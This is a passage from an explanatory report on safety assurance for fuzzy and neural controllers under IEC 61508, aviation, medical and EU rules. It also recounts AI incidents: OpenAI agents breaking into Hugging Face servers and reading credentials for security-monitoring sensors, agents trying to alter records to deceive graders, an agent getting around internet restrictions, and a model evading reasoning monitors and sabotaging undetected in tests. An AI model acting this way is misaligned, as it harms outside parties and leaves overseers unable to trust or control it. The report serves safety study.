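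In the other case, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, but OpenAI learned of it only in August. An outside connection can leave a record in network logs whether or not anyone can read the model, so weak monitoring is a likelier explanation than opacity for the delay of at least six weeks. Opacity may have more to do with why the access happened.

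OpenAI now expects on-call staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The technical report also sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, which would allow up to an hour between detection and a pause. The agents took just under 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrative access across several groups of servers, so a pause within an hour would have been soon enough if the alert had come near the start. A person still has to respond to the alert, and OpenAI describes fully automatic shutdown as a goal.

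The incident also revealed a weakness that a kiln's trip system doesn't have, because a capable agent, unlike a kiln controller, can look for a way to disable its guard. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports that some agents tried to alter their own records to deceive the automatic graders, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors use. For such systems, the guard needs separate passwords and a separate computer as well as separate sensors.

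### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, can show supervisors a plan before the model carries it out. But this text records only part of the calculation, and it can be wrong, as when the Anthropic model incorrectly described how it did addition.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that this kind of monitoring was less reliable for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, than for the model's predecessor. The model's documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls this a "substantial decrease". Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could sometimes carry out sabotage that the monitors did not detect.

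These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, so they don't show that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but monitors matter most when the model behaves unusually. Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they were more worried that other companies would copy and extend a new design used in Astra until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all.

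A runtime guard can use written reasoning as a sensor, but the complex controller can influence its reading. The reasoning is still worth having, and it would apparently have given an early warning in July, but a guard that relies on it alone isn't independent of the controller. Records of what an agent does, such as the files it opens and the connections it makes, are harder to falsify if a separate system keeps them. However, they show an action only once it has begun, so the guard has less time to stop it.

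## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

A company that wants to run something dangerous with a fuzzy controller or a neural network usually has to convince a reviewer first, such as a safety assessor, an aviation authority or an insurer. In most industries, standards list the kinds of evidence these reviewers expect. Many of those standards predate the widespread use of machine learning, so they suit hand-written fuzzy controllers fairly well but neural networks badly.

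*Safety Relevant Design of a Fuzzy Controller* (Schildt and Kahn) describes a controller that can serve as a test case. It takes a temperature error, the change in that error and the steam pressure as inputs, and uses 86 rules to adjust a heater and a cooling valve. Suppose it runs a boiler, and a competitor offers a neural network for the same job. The network takes the same three inputs, was trained on operators' records, and now has fixed weights.

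### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the boiler, the main claim might be that it will burst no more than once in 2,000 years, provided it burns the specified fuel and somebody tests its valves every year. The safety case divides this into smaller claims, for instance that at least one rule covers each state in the operating range, that the closed loop is stable and that a dead sensor leads to a shutdown. Each of these needs its own evidence, such as a proof or a test log. A reviewer then looks for evidence that doesn't support its claim, such as a stability proof that ignores the delay in the thermometer.

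Assurance cases don't prescribe the kind of evidence, which makes them attractive for machine learning. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends them because the usual method of looking up safety measures in a table hardly works for learned software. But a long, well-organized argument can still be weak. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) quote a warning from the draft of UL 4600, a standard that requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles, that conformance "is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle". They add that the draft lists what to argue but not how.

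### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, takes a more prescriptive approach. It deals with safety functions, such as closing the fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. As ISA (2024) explains, each function consists of sensors, a logic unit and a final element such as a valve, and has to meet a safety integrity level (SIL) that engineers derive from an analysis of the hazards. The level sets a limit on dangerous failures:

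| SIL | Function needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Suppose the boiler's owner accepts one burst in 2,000 years, and the controller lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years. A separate trip system may then fail in at most

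$$\frac{1/2000}{1/10} = \frac{1}{200}$$

of those events, which puts it at SIL 2. If the network let the pressure rise dangerously every year, the trip system could fail only once in 2,000 events, which is SIL 3. And if there were no trip system, the controller itself would have to keep the rate of bursts below one in 2,000 years, or about $5.7 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. That is also SIL 3.

The easiest way to get either controller accepted is therefore to leave safety to the trip system. IEC 61508 allows the controller to stay outside the safety system if its owner claims a dangerous failure rate no lower than one in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). Harper reported similar advice from a discussion among safety engineers in 2000, who recommended designing the AI out of the system. If the customer insisted on keeping it, they would isolate it or interlock it with conventional parts, and if that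 was impossible, they would withdraw from the project. With a good trip system, the assessor asks much the same about the fuzzy controller and the network, namely how often it puts the boiler into an unsafe state and whether it shares any sensors or valves with the trip system.

### Two controllers under IEC 61508

When the controller itself has to meet a safety integrity level (SIL), its software is assessed differently from its hardware. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from records of other relays, but software doesn't wear out. It fails because of design mistakes. IEC 61508 therefore grades software development techniques at each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended", instead of setting a failure rate for software. The assessor checks whether the developers used suitable techniques and used them properly.

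Schildt and Kahn's design suits this approach. It divides the software into an operating system, standard fuzzy routines and the rule base. Assessors need to validate the first two parts only once, and then check only the rule base for each new plant. Every cycle performs the same operations and takes the same time. The rules are stored in read-only memory, so nothing can alter them during operation. If the program stops scanning its rules, or if no rule is active for a set time, a simple circuit blocks the commands and the plant shuts down.

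Schildt and Kahn argue that even an expert with no training in computing could validate the rules. This is plausible for 86 rules, but their example would still take the expert some work. With seven fuzzy sets for each of two inputs, three for the pressure, and two outputs, a full table has $7 \times 7 \times 3 \times 2 = 294$ entries. If every rule mentions all three inputs, as the printed ones do, at least 208 entries are empty. Neighbouring rules may cover some of these gaps, and a shutdown may be the right response to others, but the safety case has to show which. One printed rule also has the conclusion "H_Medium", which isn't in the list of fuzzy sets. It is probably a misprint for "N_Medium", and an automatic check would catch it. The approach is promising, but Schildt and Kahn report no certification, so their paper isn't a precedent.

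For the network, the same techniques apply to the program that multiplies and adds the weights, but the standard has no technique for checking the weights themselves. One entry in its software architecture table mentions AI. Braband and Schäbe reproduce it as "Artificial intelligence / fault correction", graded NR (not recommended) at SIL 2, 3 and 4. According to *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021), the technique is "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1. Developers can still use a technique graded NR if they justify it in detail and get the assessor's agreement.

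People disagree about what this entry covers. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats it, along with the standard's objections to systems that reconfigure themselves, as part of a general barrier to learned software, and concludes that such software cannot meet the standard directly. Braband and Schäbe read it more narrowly, as a rule about AI that repairs faults in a control system while it is running. On their reading, the entry doesn't apply to a network that is itself the controller. This fits the wording better, but it still leaves the network's makers without an accepted technique to point to.

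The standard's explanation of the entry seems to be written for rule-based programs. It recommends AI for forecasting and correcting faults because "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these". An engineer can derive and check Schildt and Kahn's 86 rules this way, but not a neural network's weights.

#### A failure budget for the network

Braband and Schäbe suggest treating the network's mistakes like random hardware failures and giving them part of the SIL's allowance. They illustrate this with a program that sorts objects into two groups by comparing one number with a threshold, where the numbers in each group follow a normal distribution. Suppose the boiler network calculates a danger score that averages 0 in safe states and 8 in dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and it shuts the boiler down at scores above 4. The chance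 of missing a dangerous state is then

$$\Phi(4 - 8) = \Phi(-4) \approx \frac{1}{32{,}000},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On its own, this would be good enough for SIL 4. But the developers estimated the average of 8 from their training records. If dangerous states on the customer's boiler average 7 instead, the chance becomes $\Phi(-3)$, or about 1 in 740, which is only good enough for SIL 2.

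Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the form of the distribution is known. With real data, developers also have to justify that assumption, and a good average score is not enough. Braband and Schäbe show this with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. The four have almost identical averages, spreads and best-fitting lines, but in one the points follow a curve and in another a single point determines the slope.

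Test hours are unlikely to make up for this. If the network has no trip system behind it and may use half the boiler's allowance, it would have to run for about 12,000 years without a failure to show by testing alone that it stays within that share. Braband and Schäbe also consider relying on a record of past use, which they say would need 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The $3/n$ rule also gives 300 million hours for the least demanding end of SIL 4, but only 300,000 for the least demanding end of SIL 1. Braband and Schäbe find that such records are hard to accumulate, and conclude that the assessor has to analyse the model itself.

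The fuzzy controller uses none of this allowance, because the standard treats failures of ordinary software as design mistakes that good methods make negligible. This is a little generous, since either controller fails when the boiler reaches a state its makers got wrong. The assessor can at least ask an experienced operator about each of the 86 rules. The operator's review is a good reason to trust the rules more, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong.

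### New standards for learned software

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 was the first international document on AI in functional safety. According to Standards Australia's *SA TR ISO/IEC 5469:2024* (2024), it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and contains no requirements.

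The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can specify the properties the system needs and know methods for achieving them. For class III, no such methods exist. The boiler's fuzzy controller belongs in class I, if it counts as AI. The network probably belongs in class II, since it has only three inputs. Engineers could test every combination of 100 values per input, which takes a million calculations, and use a verifier to bound the output between those points. They couldn't do this for a network that takes camera images of the flame as input.

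These classes will matter more under the third edition of IEC 61508, which the IEC is preparing to replace the 2010 edition. According to a clause in the draft text from BSI, the British standards body, the new edition applies to class I software without additions, and to class II software together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to the 2024 report. The clause provides no route for class III software.

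Neither document was finished in the first half of 2026. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on Part 3 of TS 22440, which contains worked examples, on 11 April. On 1 June, the IEC registered for formal approval the final text of the part of IEC 61508 that contains the definitions. A developer working to the 2010 edition should ask the assessor early whether the new edition will apply by the time the boiler is ready, and whether it keeps the entry on fault correction.

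*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), interim advice from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, acknowledges a gap between how people build AI and what safety standards recommend. It says developers will have to fill this gap with alternative safety arguments, which it organizes around ten topics, including data, security, human factors and maintenance. It notes that UK authorities may accept an argument from first principles where no standard exists, but warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

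### Aircraft

If the two controllers regulated an aircraft's cabin air instead of a boiler, the fuzzy one would go through the usual process for airborne software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). Developers write requirements, trace every piece of code to a requirement, and test more thoroughly when a failure could have worse consequences. A fuzzy rule fits easily into this process because it is almost a requirement already. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in the code can change the outcome of its decision.

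A neural network can achieve full code coverage in testing without proving much. Its program is mostly one loop of multiplications and additions, so a few inputs exercise nearly all the code, whatever the weights are. A fuzzy controller can have the same weakness if a single loop reads its rules from a table. The assessor should therefore check whether the tests activated every rule and ran every line of code.

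The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed additional guidance for machine learning. Its 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and in November 2025 the agency began turning this approach into formal specifications with its proposal NPA 2025-07. The main new idea is learning assurance, planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. Developers have to show that their data are complete and representative for the intended use, that the trained model performs well on data it hasn't seen, and that the version running on the aircraft behaves like the one they tested.

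EASA's approach also requires developers to define the operating domain in detail and to monitor whether the system stays within it. A list of temperature and pressure ranges may not be enough. For example, every engine in the data Henry and colleagues used for their turbofan tree wore out until it failed, without repairs, and they count this as part of the domain in which the tree's output is valid. An airline that repairs its engines is outside that domain even if every sensor reading is within range. The tree would also still need learning assurance despite its readable rules, because a program fitted its numbers to data.

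EASA distinguishes between the explanations pilots and engineers need. A pilot may need to know within seconds why the system recommends a descent and whether to rely on it. Engineers and accident investigators need recordings and methods for analysing the model's behaviour afterwards. The cabin's fuzzy controller could show both groups its active rules, though a pilot would probably prefer "cooling reduced because of low pressure" to a list of membership degrees.

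In 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, which is a plan for developing methods and sets no requirements for applicants. The FAA wants to proceed in small steps, starting with less critical uses, and it separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It also intends to build on industry standards, the most relevant being ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. That project deals mainly with models whose training ends before they enter service, and it extends the existing development process with steps for managing data and training. Both controllers for the cabin would be fixed in service, so the FAA's distinction would put them in the same group, separate from a fuzzy controller that rewrites its own rules in flight.

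### European law

The EU's AI Act applies only to "AI systems", which it defines mainly by their ability to infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's introductory text, excludes systems based on rules defined only by people to carry out operations automatically, which seems to describe the boiler's 86 rules. But it also includes systems that infer from knowledge encoded by people, and the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example.

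The network is plainly an AI system. A simple fuzzy controller is probably outside the definition, because its makers decided in advance what it does with every combination of readings, and a table of formulas could replace it. The answer is less clear for a large fuzzy expert system that uses the conclusions of some rules as conditions for others, since this looks more like the reasoning in the Commission's medical example. If a genetic algorithm chose the rules, people did not define them alone, and the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts would make the final decision.

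The Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and certain safety components of products that EU law already regulates. A network used to prevent explosions in a district-heating boiler would probably qualify, but one used only to save fuel might not if an independent trip system prevents explosions.

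Under Article 14, the makers of a high-risk system have to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override it;
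- stop it safely.

None of this requires them to follow the internal calculation, so the makers of an opaque network can comply. They may find it harder to explain the network's limits, which they have to discover by experiment. A stop button alone is weak evidence of effective oversight if the boiler's operator has only 100 seconds to press it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as heating supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

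Becker and colleagues noted that the Machinery Regulation the European Commission proposed in 2021 would require an outside body to test any AI component with a safety function, so manufacturers could no longer approve such components themselves. The final regulation, which applies from January 2027, limits this requirement to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A hand-written rule base is clearly exempt. The network's maker might argue that fixed weights don't evolve, but should confirm this with the authorities before relying on it.

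### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cares less about whether an algorithm uses rules or weights than about what the device does and whether the algorithm changes. If either of the two controllers regulated the temperature of an incubator for newborns, the maker would have to show the FDA that the device is safe and effective for its intended use before selling it. The FDA did this kind of review for the insulin pump with the partly fuzzy algorithm, based on trials of the whole device.

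After that, a change to the algorithm that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review, whether the maker edits a fuzzy rule or retrains a network. This is a greater burden for a network whose makers want to improve it whenever new data arrive than for a fuzzy controller, whose rules may stay the same for years.

A 2022 US law allows the FDA to approve planned changes to medical devices in advance. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI devices, the maker's plan should describe each intended change, how the maker will carry it out and test it, and its benefits and risks. For the incubator, the plan might allow retraining on data from more hospitals, provided the new version keeps the temperature within 0.3 degrees of the target in a fixed set of tests. It wouldn't allow the maker to add a camera or extend the incubator's use to adults. The law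 isn't limited to AI, so the maker of the fuzzy incubator could also use such a plan to adjust its membership functions.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI published it on 28 September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and another agent had got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI would like the documentation to become a full safety case eventually, but calls this an "aspirational north star". It doubts that these cases can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

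The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the proposed measures. Under these proposals, developers would clean up their training data, partly by hand, and penalize models that cheat to get a higher score. They would track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and block a run if this recognition passes a set threshold. The programs that score the model would not have access to its written reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to hide its plans from the monitors. Developers would also let partly trained versions of the model attack their own test environment to find weaknesses.

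The approval process is in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Several senior managers, such as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Compared with the evidence for a boiler controller, the proposal looks like this:

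| | Fuzzy boiler controller | OpenAI's proposed training run |
|---|---|---|
| What the case covers | A fixed set of rules | A model that training keeps changing |
| Evidence about behaviour | Rule checks, proofs and tests | Data reviews, alignment tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| Protection if it misbehaves | Independent trip system | Isolated test environment and live monitoring |
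| Records | Readings, active rules and commands | Agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter |
| Response to an alarm | Automatic shutdown | Automatic pause, for instance if staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert in time |
| Who approves it | Assessor independent of the designers | Senior managers of the company |

The row on what the case covers explains most of the other rows. The boiler's assessor examines the same rules that will later run the boiler. A training run exists to change the model, so tests of an early version are weak evidence about a later, more capable one. The case for a training run therefore has to rely heavily on containment, which serves as the interlock that the safety engineers recommended in 2000. The boiler's owner can calculate how reliable the trip system has to be, but nobody has a sound way to calculate how often an isolated environment will fail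 to contain a model that doesn't exist yet.

Approval is easier to improve. IEC 61508 requires more independence from assessors as the SIL rises, and at SIL 4 they should come from a separate organization. OpenAI's managers have a commercial interest in the run, even if one of them is responsible for safety. The blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, as he writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He wants an attempt at forbidden behaviour to count as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. Engineers in other industries investigate near misses in the same way, because if a trip system had to save a boiler, the controller went wrong. Thezvi considers the proposal far better than current practice, but doubts that all its measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

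The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company also describes training frontier models without live internet access as responsible. An outside assessor would need to see the cases themselves, including any run that a manager vetoed, to judge how well the process works.
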